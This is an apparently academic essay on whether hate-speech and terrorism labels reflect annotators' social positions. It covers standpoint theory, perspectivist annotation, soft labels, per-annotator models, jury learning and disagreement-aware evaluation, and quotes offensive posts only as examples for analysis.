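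1. Words such as "hateful" and "terrorist" describe and evaluate at the same time.
2. To apply them, an annotator needs background knowledge and a sense of what counts as harm.
3. Background knowledge and the sense of harm both vary with social position.
4. Therefore no label is free of the annotator's position.

Philosophers call the ideas behind such words thick concepts. Calling a woman "courageous", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. "Terrorist" is unusual because people agree far more about the condemnation than about whom it covers, as Rigstad (2008) notes in *The Senses of Terrorism*. The word "terror" has not always carried that condemnation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jacobins of the French Revolution used it for their own policies without embarrassment.

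If someone could separate a label's description from its evaluation, annotators of any background could apply the description. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is possible. John McDowell argued that an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" could not predict which new cases insiders would call chaste, because those cases have only the evaluation in common. R. M. Hare disagreed, and thought an outsider with no sympathy for the morality could still notice how the old cases resemble one another and extend the pattern.

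Anyone who writes a detailed codebook is in effect assuming that Hare was right. Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed that people can apply a detailed substitute for "hateful" consistently, but not that the substitute covers the same posts as the word. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), which concerns comments on Maltese news about migration and LGBTIQ+ people, proposes leaving the label "hate speech" out of annotation schemes because the category has no clear edge. This makes the annotators' job easier, but a moderator who uses their labels still has to decide which comments are bad enough to remove.

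Even if McDowell is right, the argument that every label reflects the annotator's social position is incomplete. Bernard Williams, who supported him, thought an anthropologist could follow insiders' use of a word by imaginatively grasping its point, without accepting it. For example, an atheist can learn quite reliably what a devout village will call blasphemous. If Williams is right, an annotator needs to understand a standpoint, which she can do by study, but doesn't need to occupy it.

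Hardly anyone would dispute the second premise, which a killing in Northern Ireland illustrates. In 1972 the Provisional IRA abducted and killed Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten. It said she had been an informer for the British Army, which her family has always denied. Cardiff University's *Philosophizing about Terrorism* observes that an informer was a combatant from the IRA's standpoint. To decide whether this was an attack on a civilian, a coder has to ask whether McConville passed on information and whether doing so makes a person a legitimate target. Evidence could settle the first question but not the second.

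Labelling hate speech involves the same mixture. *Conceptual frontiers in the understanding of hate speech* asks whether using the slur "poof" against a straight man is hate speech and, if so, who the victim is. An annotator who is unsure what the harm consists of can't answer that by knowing the man's sexuality and the history of the word.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, an empirical claim that can be more true of one task than of another. Knowledge varies with social position, but people can pass it on, as Kennedy and colleagues did with their pop-up notes about slurs. The sense of harm varies too, but a codebook can set a rule, for instance that informers count as civilians. To establish that *no* label is free of position, someone would have to show that training and rules never remove this variation on any post. That looks false for easy cases, since annotators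 of almost every background will label a call to kill all members of a religion as hateful.

An advocate might reply that this agreement only shows a standpoint that nearly everyone shares. If so, saying that a label "reflects the annotator's position" no longer implies that a different annotator would have given a different label, and most people who worry about neutrality want to know whether one would.

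### Influence, knowledge and disclosure

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims: that an annotator's social position always influences her labels, that targets of hate or violence know more about it, and that dataset makers should state the standpoint from which they labelled the data. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

An annotator's social position can influence her labels without giving her relevant knowledge. Growing up in a garrison town will probably affect how a coder reads reports about the army. She may have learned to tell a patrol from a raid, or just to think of soldiers as decent people.

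Standpoint theorists separately argue that targets know more, and *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) applies this argument to hate speech. People who have long been mistreated develop concepts, habits of attention and pattern recognition that help them notice mistreatment. One such concept is "misogynoir", prejudice aimed specifically at Black women. On this account, people achieve a standpoint by developing these tools, so being born into the group isn't enough. Haraway is also wary of romanticising the oppressed. Their views are not "innocent", she writes, and need the same critical examination as anyone's. She prefers them because people subject to power are the least likely to fall for the god trick.

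Some cases fit this view. An annotator who knows that antisemites put triple parentheses around the names of Jews will flag posts that her colleagues miss. She can teach them that code in one sentence, but her advantage would last longer with codes that nobody has written down yet. Only experiments can show whether experience of this kind makes labels better overall.

The argument is harder to apply to war. Standpoint theory favours the perspective of the oppressed, but both sides in a conflict may have a good claim to be oppressed. A group that governs a country can be a persecuted minority in the province where the fighting is, and one village may have lost people to both the army and the rebels. Survivors know what happened to them but may know little about what their own side did nearby. The theory gives no basis for ranking one set of survivors above the other. Harding's advice to start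 from several lives that conflict with one another is more useful here than searching for the group that knows best.

The case for disclosure rests on a much weaker claim than the view that every label reflects the annotator's social position. Even if position affected only one label in twenty, users of a dataset would want to know who made the labels and how. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that a ground truth is reliable only for particular contexts, and that its makers should document their choices and say how other choices might have changed the result. The makers of a conflict dataset could usefully report which newspapers the coders read, in which languages, and who wrote the rule for coding unclaimed attacks.

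A table of the annotators' ages and ethnicities would probably help less. Munir and colleagues cite research in which demographic attributes predicted individual labels poorly. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) object in *Label from Somewhere* that fixed categories hide which parts of a person's identity matter for a given judgement. Being a parent, for example, might affect how someone reads one text but not the next. The researchers asked annotators to say, while judging each text, which parts of their background seemed relevant.

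Disclosure also repairs nothing. If coders named the wrong attacker at the market, the entry stays wrong after the team publishes their nationalities.

### When the standpoint belongs to the client

So far the argument has treated annotators as the source of the standpoint in the data. Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang focus instead on the power held over annotators in their 2022 paper, "Studying Up Machine Learning Data: Why Talk About Bias When We Mean Power?" The institutional version of the argument is that clients and managers set the categories, and annotators who depend on the work apply them whatever their own views.

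*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), which cites Miceli and colleagues, gives an example from image labelling. Annotation companies give their workers a list of races ("White", "Hispanic", "African American", "Asian", "Indian" or "Ambiguous") and tell them to sort a client's photographs into these categories. A worker who thinks a man in a photograph is Arab can't label him as Arab. She can choose "White" or "Ambiguous", but the dataset won't record what she thought. Replacing her with an Arab annotator wouldn't help, because he would have the same list.

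A hate speech label can also reflect the platform's policy rather than the annotator's social position. Suppose a policy protects religions but not castes. Dalit annotators, who belong to the groups at the bottom of the Hindu caste system, may recognise a caste insult immediately and still have to mark the post as acceptable. If they mark it as hateful, a reviewer will count it as an error, and they could lose their jobs if they make too many errors. Similarly, a ministry that pays for a database of terrorist incidents can choose a definition that excludes its own air strikes, whatever the coders think.

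The institutional version explains why annotators from very different backgrounds can agree closely once they have detailed instructions, which the individual version has trouble explaining. Defenders of procedure count this agreement as a success, while on the institutional version it shows how completely the instruction writer's standpoint has replaced the annotators' own. Röttger and colleagues' results fit both descriptions, and more agreement data of the same kind won't decide between them. Reading the instructions and asking who objects to them would help.

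Clients clearly have power over categories, given how the industry works, but it is less clear how often this changes labels. Many clients want roughly what their annotators would have wanted anyway, and a bad category can come from haste or ignorance as well as from a client's interests. The argument also doesn't show who *should* write the categories. If annotators or the groups attacked in the posts wrote them, the dataset would reflect their standpoint, and people who disagreed could make the same complaint.

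### Distortion, relativism and groups with one mind

A common objection is that a person's background can influence a judgment without distorting it. Hospitals employ radiologists because their medical training influences how they read scans. Similarly, an annotator's label may depend heavily on her history and still be correct.

Harding agrees with this. She denies that all social values have the same bad effect on research, and claims that values which advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks she wants to discredit all knowledge shaped by the knower's social position. But her claim is hard to apply to a contested post. Some of the people who labelled the tweet about Democrats terrorising old folks may have thought they were protecting democracy by flagging it, and others by leaving it alone.

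Critics also worry that if every label comes from a position, the army's account of the market killing might be true for the army and the villagers' account true for the villagers. Haraway and Harding both reject this relativism. Haraway calls it a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally, and so another version of the god trick. Harding accepts that people believe different things but denies that their beliefs are equally good. For example, the claim that the earth is flat conflicts with the claim that it is round, so at most one is true.

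Some later writing is less careful. According to *Discipline and Label* (2024), ground truth in computer science does not exist independently of the minds of developers and annotators. That is true of the labels in a dataset, which people create, but it would be wrong about the events those labels describe, such as who fired on the market.

Standpoint theorists reject relativism, which raises the question of how far they differ from people who simply want better procedures. Harding herself asks why researchers shouldn't keep the ideal of neutrality and adopt a stricter method for reaching it. She answers that this would encourage the belief that results can be entirely independent of history. Yet she keeps the notion of objectivity, partly because it distinguishes how a group wants the world to be from how it is. A careful ACLED reviewer wants to protect the same distinction. The practical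 difference is that Harding would look for people outside the organisation who are likely to object to its rules.

Haraway and Harding do not assume that members of a group think alike, so another complaint about the view, that it lets a single Muslim annotator supply "the Muslim perspective", rests on a misreading of them. Haraway writes that identity does not produce science, and Harding insists that there is no typical woman's life and that feminist accounts contradict one another because women's lives conflict. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs that communities have reclaimed, also starts from the hypothesis that members of the same community will often disagree about whether a text containing one is hateful.

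The complaint does apply to projects that recruit five gay annotators, take a majority vote and present the result as what gay people think. The vote hides the views of the annotators who were outvoted, which is the same fault that the critics found in ordinary datasets. Standpoint theorists can condemn this without contradicting themselves. But the more they stress variety within groups, the less anyone can infer what an annotator knows from her group, and the harder it is to decide whom to recruit.

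### Whether the claim can be tested

If agreement between annotators is evidence of a shared standpoint and disagreement is evidence of different ones, no result could count against the view. Anyone who carelessly combines the individual and institutional versions of the view will have this problem.

Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same task and comparing what follows from each. This offers a way to address the problem, although they don't present it as one. In one of their examples, a program sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pixels using five broader types, a newly trained program reached 92 per cent. They also describe a widely used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, whose creator put species of unknown edibility among the poisonous ones, so people using it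 now can't tell which those were.

These examples show that a ground truth could have been different, but not that anyone's social position was responsible, since caution about mushrooms is not limited to one class or nation. To test the claim about position, a team would have to vary the annotators' social positions while keeping the codebook constant.

Suppose that a panel of five Hindus and a panel of five Muslims label the same 200 posts, and their majority labels differ on 36. Some of that difference could be chance, because two panels of Hindus might differ on 30 of the same posts. Only the extra six would then suggest that religion mattered, and researchers would need many panels to be sure that those six weren't also due to chance. If the excess disappeared when they repeated the exercise with a more detailed codebook, the third premise would be false for that task, at least for those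 two groups.

Comparing the Hindu and Muslim panels would miss any prejudice they share, the kind that worries Harding most. So the team should also recruit the people with most reason to object, such as members of a group that both panels look down on. If their labels also matched, using a codebook they had helped to criticise, an advocate could still say that everyone involved shares some deeper standpoint. No comparison between annotators could refute that claim, and the team would have no reason to change any label because of it.

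## The view that disagreement should be kept, and how it is recorded and modelled

Perspectivists start from the premise that people who understand the words and take the task seriously still disagree about some posts. This is a weaker claim than saying that a social position lies behind every label. They argue that a majority vote on such posts reflects who happened to be in the annotator pool. If most Democrats would call the tweet about terrorising old folks offensive and most Republicans wouldn't, its label depends largely on whether more of the five annotators were Democrats or Republicans.

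Majority voting can also make labels contradict one another. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, imagine two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different panels. Most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't, so one sentence enters the dataset as hate speech and the other as harmless. The classifier then has to learn from contradictory labels, even though every annotator may have been consistent.

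Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all hold. Plank accepts a single ground truth for questions such as whether an image contains a bird. When the question is whether a comment is toxic, several answers may be plausible, and the spread of answers is then information about the comment. Plank still counts slips of attention as errors, and concedes that there is no settled way to separate them from genuine variation. This is a large concession because the argument covers only reasonable differences, and keeping the votes of three annotators in ten who flagged a post because they misread it would preserve a mistake.

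### Weak and strong perspectivism

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two versions of the view. Weak perspectivism gathers several people's judgements and then combines them into one label, perhaps by giving reliable annotators more weight or by having experts talk until they agree. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels when training and testing the classifier.

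By this definition, Dawid and Skene's model is a weak perspectivist method and many defenders of procedure are weak perspectivists, so the dispute is over the strong version.

Sirotkina, whose classifier predicts how different audiences will rate a political image, says that weak perspectivism assumes a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it than others, while strong perspectivism assumes that several answers can be valid. She recommends the weak version for factual tasks such as detecting events, and the strong version for evaluative tasks such as judging toxicity. Using the strong version on a factual task risks treating noise as a perspective.

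The market killing involves both sorts of task. Suppose that five coders read the same reports, and three name the rebel group while two enter "unidentified gunmen". A strong perspectivist dataset would record 0.6 for the rebels. That figure is the share of coders who accepted the army's accusation, not the probability that the rebels did it, and asking fifty more coders to read the same press release wouldn't help establish who did. Giving each source its own column would be more useful, because the dataset would then keep both the accusation and the denial. If the coders also had to say whether the killing was "terrorism", as they understand the word, their disagreement would be worth keeping because it would show how people use the word.

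A team can't tell from low agreement which version it needs. Basile and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from subjective to objective, partly according to how much people agree, and they think perspectivism is relevant to medicine too. One of their examples is detecting ischaemia (a shortage of blood supply) from recordings of brain activity, where doctors reached a kappa of only 0.29. But each patient either had ischaemia or didn't, so the low kappa shows that the recordings are hard to read, not that both answers were right.

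### What a dataset has to record

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail in published labels. The most common is a single label per item. Some teams publish the share of annotators who chose each label. Others publish every annotator's labels under an anonymous number, and a few also describe the annotators.

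Individual labels contain information that is lost when only the share of annotators who chose each label is recorded. If the same five annotators split 3–2 on two posts, the shares are identical, but only the individual labels show whether the same two people dissented both times. If they did, that would suggest they differ systematically from the others.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used individual labels to check how well majority votes represent the people who cast them. In one dataset, 1,481 people had judged the sentiment of 14,071 texts, and about a third of these annotators agreed very little with the majority labels. Average agreement with the majority, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). Agreement did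 not differ significantly between men and women, or among conservatives, moderates and liberals.

Prabhakaran and colleagues want teams to release individual labels, add demographic information where they can do so responsibly, and document how they recruited annotators and assigned work. One format for this documentation is a data statement, which teams publish with a dataset to briefly describe its texts and the people behind it. Basile and colleagues want teams to report the annotators' expertise, pay and instructions, how long the work took, and how the team combined the labels.

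Most questionnaires ask about age, gender, race and politics. Some also ask about values or relevant experience, which may help, since demographic attributes predict an individual's labels poorly. Annotators can also say how sure they are. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, turned annotators' confidence and second choices into graded labels, and classifiers trained on these did better even when the test had one right answer per item. Their tasks were objective. On hate speech, the method could blur the distinction between one annotator's uncertainty and disagreement among annotators. One annotator who is 60 per cent sure that a post is hateful would produce a label of 0.6, and so would ten annotators who are all certain but split 6–4.

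Asking annotators to explain their labels in writing is probably the best way to tell a mistake from a difference in perspective. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. The annotators then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. If nobody accepts an explanation, including the person who wrote it, the label is very likely an error. A hate speech project could copy this procedure, but annotators might reject an explanation because they dislike its politics.

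But collecting annotators' reasons is expensive. When Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowd workers to reflect on how their backgrounds affected their judgements, the task took 32 minutes on average, even though each worker made judgements in only two rounds. At £9 an hour, this comes to £4.80 per person. The task also burdened the workers by asking them to reveal personal and sometimes painful experiences to strangers.

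Detailed records threaten privacy as well. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) note in *Jury Learning* that sexual orientation is very private but may be exactly what a team wants to know about an annotator, and that attackers can sometimes link anonymous records to real people. The danger may be greater for conflict data. A coder who lives in the country she codes could face reprisals if a public file revealed that she had blamed the army for a string of killings. Removing her name won't protect her if the file gives her age, ethnicity and home district. For a project like that, it seems wiser to publish only the share of coders who chose each label, or to show individual labels only to vetted researchers, than to release everything.

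### How many annotators each use needs

A project with a budget for 30,000 labels can collect three for each of 10,000 posts or ten for each of 3,000. Plank suspects that fewer posts with more labels each might train a classifier just as well, but calls the right balance an open question. The balance surely depends on what the labels are for.

Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for a yes-or-no question if the team wants one label per post and wants to be sure that the majority isn't due to chance. With 12, a 10–2 vote passes a two-sided significance test at the 5 per cent level, but a 9–3 vote doesn't. With five, even a unanimous vote falls just short. In one method they describe, the team discards any post without a significant majority, which gives cleaner labels but loses the posts that perspectivists care about.

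Measuring how contested a particular post is takes many annotators. If 30 per cent of all possible annotators would call it hateful, the share in a panel of ten will typically differ from that figure by about 14 percentage points. Getting within ten points 95 per cent of the time would require about 80 annotators.

Comparing groups is harder still. If a tenth of the annotator pool belongs to the group that a post attacks, and each post goes to five annotators at random, about 59 per cent of posts will get no label from anyone in that group. The team can deliberately recruit members of the group or use a model to predict how they would have labelled the posts.

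### Training on shares

A classifier takes in a text and gives a probability for each label. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far this probability is from a target, and the computer adjusts the classifier to make the loss smaller. If *p* is the target for "hateful" and *q* is the classifier's probability, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is:

loss = −[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

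Suppose three of ten annotators call a post hateful. Majority vote sets *p* to 0, so training pushes *q* towards 0, just as it would if nobody had called the post hateful. A soft label sets *p* to 0.3 instead. A classifier that outputs 0.05 then has a loss of 0.93, and one that outputs 0.3 has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. The classifier therefore learns to predict the share of annotators who would call a post hateful.

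A program can do much the same without soft labels by picking one annotator's vote at random on each pass through the data. Over many passes, the post will be labelled "hateful" about 30 per cent of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the two methods have the same loss on average, and compare them on 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled.

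With all the votes, soft labels and random picking matched the spread of human answers about equally well, with an average cross-entropy of 0.51, against 0.73 for majority vote (lower is better). With only five votes per photograph, soft labels scored 0.59 and random picking 0.56, still better than majority vote using all the votes. This suggests that a classifier can learn from rough estimates of how the votes split, because errors on individual items tend to cancel out. The experiment would be worth repeating on hate speech, where people disagree much more than they do about photographs of animals and vehicles.

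Soft labels made little difference to which answer the classifier ranked first. Accuracy was 87 per cent with them and 86 per cent with majority vote. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions in text. Keeping disagreement brought the predicted probabilities closer to the annotators' uncertainty but did not necessarily raise F1.

People who measure abuse may gain much more from keeping disagreement. If 30 per cent of annotators would call each of 100 posts hateful, majority labels give a total of zero hateful posts. Adding up the shares gives 30, which is how many an annotator would flag on average. Neither total is wrong, but a report of "no hate speech" would surprise many readers.

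### Predicting individual annotators

A soft label of 0.3 from ten annotators doesn't show which three objected. They could be spread across the pool, or they could be the only three members of the group that the post attacks.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues preserve disagreement by training a network with a separate output for each annotator. The network turns each post into 768 numbers, and every output uses these same numbers to predict one annotator's label. The training loss adds up the errors only for annotators who labelled the post. Once trained, the network can predict every annotator's label for any post. If the user needs a single label, it takes a majority vote of the predictions.

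They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by about three of 18 annotators. The new network predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. The share of flagged posts that had the label "hate" rose from 50 to 59 per cent, but the share of hateful posts that the network caught fell from 69 to 60 per cent. The result may therefore appeal more to people worried about wrongful removals than to those worried about abuse.

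Two of the posts illustrate the trade-off. A quarter of the annotators who saw "Are the democrats guilty of treason?" called it hateful. The ordinary classifier flagged it, but the new network matched the majority and did not. Two thirds of the annotators called "They should force the 'refugees' to wear this crap" hateful. The ordinary classifier flagged this post too, but the new network missed it.

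To my mind the spread of predictions is more valuable than the small gain in F1.

The network's 18 predictions show how divided the annotators would be. A simple measure of this division is the share of yes predictions multiplied by the share of no predictions, which can't exceed 0.25. It averaged 0.05 when the network was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. A platform could therefore let the network handle posts on which its predictions agree and send the others to a human moderator.

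The method works less well when annotators have contributed few labels. In an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, 29 had contributed fewer than 1,000 labels to the training data, and some had never used a particular label. The network outperformed an ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators who had contributed the most labels, it outperformed the classifier on four, though the two methods' scores varied enough between runs to overlap.

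Annotator embeddings work better with large pools of annotators. An embedding is a list of numbers that the model learns for each annotator, and *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) combines it with the numbers that represent the text. The model predicts the label a given annotator would give a text, and training compares that prediction with the label they gave. People who label alike end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use what it learned from one annotator's labels to predict another's. Unlike the single severity score in a Rasch model, an embedding can also represent someone who is strict about attacks on Christians and lenient about attacks on Muslims.

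Another option is to group annotators who often agree and model each group, as Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Majority Voting*. For example, 11 annotators of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin formed three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, including hate speech in African languages, they found that grouping worked better than modelling each annotator or using only the majority label.

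However, they scored every method on how well it predicted majority labels. Their result is good evidence that keeping disagreement during training helps a classifier predict the majority label, but it doesn't show that the classifier represents the annotators who were outvoted. Some of the "majority" labels also weren't majorities, because the hate speech dataset's makers chose "hate" when four annotators split 2–2 in five of the African languages.

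### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues let the user decide whose predicted votes count. Their model takes in a comment, an annotator's identity number and that person's questionnaire answers. It predicts how toxic the annotator would find the comment, from 0 to 4, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the annotator's actual rating. The design comes partly from film recommendation systems, which predict a viewer's rating of a film from their past ratings and those of similar viewers.

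The user then describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The program picks annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes and works out a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median verdict and how many juries reached a different one.

Suppose that 80 per cent of a targeted group and 35 per cent of other people would call a post hateful. A jury of 12 with two targeted members can expect this many votes for "hateful":

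2 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.35 = 5.1

With six targeted members, it can expect:

6 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.35 = 6.9

The chance of seven or more votes for "hateful" rises from 19 per cent to 61 per cent, so the median verdict changes from "not hateful" to "hateful", even though the post and everyone's opinions stay the same. The program can also search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows the user how much the verdict depends on the jury's composition.

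Gordon and colleagues trained the jury learning model on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 annotators. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using individual identities. The ordinary classifier was also much worse at predicting the ratings of Black annotators (1.12) than those of Asian annotators (0.83), and jury learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

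The researchers then asked 18 moderators from online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors found in the original data. On average, 13.6 per cent of their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's, mostly on comments that had divided annotators more than usual. Some of these verdicts would probably have differed even if the juries had matched the original pool of annotators, because the comparison changes the model as well as the mix of people. Running the same model with the original mix would separate the two effects.

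### Scoring a model when there is no single right answer

Plank complained in 2022 that most papers proposing new ways to learn from disagreement still tested them against single labels. Testing this way can make classifiers look much better than they are. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 (guessing scores 0.5) once the test took account of annotators outside the majority.

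The 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions, set two tasks, predicting the share of annotators who chose each label and predicting each annotator's own label. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If Anna calls a post hateful and Ben doesn't, a model that predicts the reverse gets the share right but both individual labels wrong. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), an entry in the previous edition, predicted individual annotators' labels as a step towards predicting the share, but observed that the scoring rewarded only correct predictions of the level of disagreement.

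Earlier editions scored predicted shares by cross-entropy, where lower is better but a perfect prediction can score worse than an imperfect one. A model that correctly predicts a 30–70 split gets 0.61, while one that gives only a 60 per cent chance of "hateful" to a post that everybody called hateful gets 0.51. The 2025 organisers switched to distances for which a perfect prediction always scores 0. For yes-or-no labels they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. If the annotators split 30–70 and the model predicts 50–50, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For ratings on a scale they used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the ratings are. When everybody rates a post 1, predicting 2 is a smaller error than predicting 6.

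Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, so the results bear on hate speech only indirectly. Opt-ICL, the system that won both tasks, gave a language model examples of an annotator's past labels and asked it to predict that person's next one. Adding the annotator's demographics made a negligible difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) came second with a similar method, and report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that adding up the predicted labels gave competitive estimates of the share of annotators choosing each label.

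Individual annotators' labels remained hard to predict. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, Opt-ICL got 28.9 per cent of individual labels wrong. Always guessing the most common label got 31.6 per cent wrong, and no other team significantly beat that baseline. These results are discouraging for proposals to simulate a jury of individual people. Models did far better on the paraphrase dataset, where the same four annotators had rated all 500 items and explained their ratings. The best system's error was 8 per cent of the length of the scale, compared with 36 per cent for always guessing the most common answer.

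When Opt-ICL predicted the share of annotators who would label a post ironic, its average distance from the actual votes was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for the simple guess. Even a perfect model wouldn't reach 0, because the votes come from only a sample of possible annotators. If 30 per cent of all possible annotators would say yes and five annotators vote, the distance between the true share and the vote averages 0.35. Irony posts had about five annotators each, so a good part of the remaining error may be noise that no model could remove.

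The organisers acknowledge that every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. But the people who run a platform want to know what its users will think, and most of those users have never labelled anything.

### Who sits on the jury, and what happens to the post

Even if a model could predict everyone's labels perfectly, a platform would still have to decide whose labels to use. Gordon and colleagues say this choice is a value judgement for the people who build the classifier. Someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. The researchers recommend publishing the jury's composition so that outsiders can challenge it, much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the removal of a juror.

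Giving extra seats to the targeted group seems reasonable when that group is easy to identify, but it is harder to identify for a post that defends the bombing of rebel-held villages. People from those villages have an obvious claim to seats, but so do people from towns that the rebels shelled, who may read the post as a defence of their own lives. Giving each group six seats would treat the two equally but leave out everyone else. Allocating seats by population would let the larger group win most votes, which is the problem perspectivists saw in majority voting. Some critics think the approach should be rejected simply because seating every point of view would give racist judgements the same standing as any other.

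Predicted jurors can't talk to each other. In a real jury, a member who recognised a coded slur could explain it, and the others might change their votes. A simulated jury counts jurors who missed the slur as votes for "not hateful".

A company still has to decide whether to remove a post when annotators disagree about it. Suppose that 30 per cent of annotators call a post hateful, and the company thinks leaving up a hateful post is three times as bad as removing a harmless one. If 0.3 were the probability that the post is hateful, the company should remove it, because 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 is more than 0.7. But a strong perspectivist can't treat 0.3 as that probability, because it is the share of people who find the post hateful, and there may be no further fact about whether it is hateful. The company then has to decide how much weight to give the three people in ten who object against the seven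 who would let the post stay.

If a platform removes posts that at least 50 per cent of annotators flag, it is back to majority vote. A threshold of 20 per cent protects small groups from abuse that others don't notice, but it also lets a determined fifth of the annotators, whatever party they support, remove political speech they dislike. Platforms can sometimes avoid the choice by adding a warning, showing the post to fewer people or letting users set their own filters, but suspending an account is a yes-or-no decision.

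Researchers who count violence have more freedom because they can publish several totals. If a dataset contains 40 incidents that at least half the coders labelled terrorism and 65 that at least a fifth gave that label, readers can check whether a claim about a war holds for both totals.

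## The view that some labels are wrong whoever gives them

If soldiers out of uniform carried out the market killing, "rebel group" is the wrong entry for the attacker even if a hundred coders choose it. Few people would dispute this about events. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) makes a similar claim about hate speech. It argues that researchers who treat racism and sexism as matters of perspective confuse whether a post is hateful with whether it offends the person reading it.

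*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) still treats every annotation as a valid expression of the annotator's perspective. That would include the judgement of an annotator who sees nothing wrong with a post calling Roma people born thieves. Cercas Curry and colleagues object that this approach gives his prejudice the same standing as anyone else's judgement.

### Hate and offence

Offence is a personal reaction, and only the person who feels it knows how strong it is. An American is more likely than a European to be offended when someone burns the US flag, and neither is mistaken. According to Cercas Curry and colleagues, racism and sexism depend instead on stereotypes that a whole society shares. Researchers can catalogue a culture's stereotypes about women, and people usually know these stereotypes even if they don't believe them. An annotator should therefore be able to recognise a stereotype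 in a post whether or not the post upsets her.

Burning a flag offends many people without stereotyping anyone. The statement "Women need to be protected" implies that women are weaker than men, but it offends few people, and some would take it as a compliment. Cercas Curry and colleagues think the difference between offence and stereotyping explains much of the disagreement in hate speech datasets. Annotators who disagree about whether such a statement is sexist may be reporting different degrees of offence, and some may be unwilling to call it sexist because they agree with it.

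They recommend recording the two things separately. Annotators would say how offensive they find a post, and their answers could differ. They would also say whether the post refers to a stereotype about a group, a question that has a right answer for a given culture and period.

This is a better question than "Is this hateful?", but it isn't enough to identify hate speech. A joke that mocks a stereotype refers to one without being hateful, while a call to kill every member of a group is hateful even if it refers to no stereotype. The paper also concedes that norms are unclear in borderline cases, which researchers often work on. So the argument is strongest for posts like the one about Roma people, and weaker for many of the posts that annotators disagree about.

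It is also hard to say what makes a majority wrong. If a society's norms determine what is racist, and nearly everyone there finds insults to Roma people acceptable, it is hard to see why those insults are racist in that society. Cercas Curry and colleagues could answer that the stereotype is in the post whether or not anybody minds it. That seems right, but it shows only that the post repeats a stereotype. To call the post hateful, a team needs a standard that doesn't depend on the society's approval, and has to be ready to defend it.

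### A definition that takes a side

People who hold this view agree with defenders of procedure that annotators should apply a stated rule instead of their own opinions. But defenders of procedure mostly ask whether annotators apply the rule evenly and whether it suits its use, while people who hold this view think the rule itself can be wrong. If a codebook leaves Roma people off its list of protected groups, they would say that every insult to Roma people in the dataset will have the wrong label, however closely the annotators agree. They accept that choosing a definition means taking a side, so they don't promise neutral labels, and they ask who may set the definition and for what reasons.

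Dataset papers seldom make this easy to judge. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text in 36 languages. Of these, 23 (17 per cent) had no definition, 71 (53 per cent) used an existing one, and 41 (30 per cent) had a new one. Of the definitions, 60 per cent name the grounds for hatred, such as race or religion, 47 per cent divide it into subtypes, and 36 per cent mention intent. The survey doesn't count how many teams argued for their choice. Borrowing a good definition can be sensible, but it also means adopting someone else's decisions about whom to protect.

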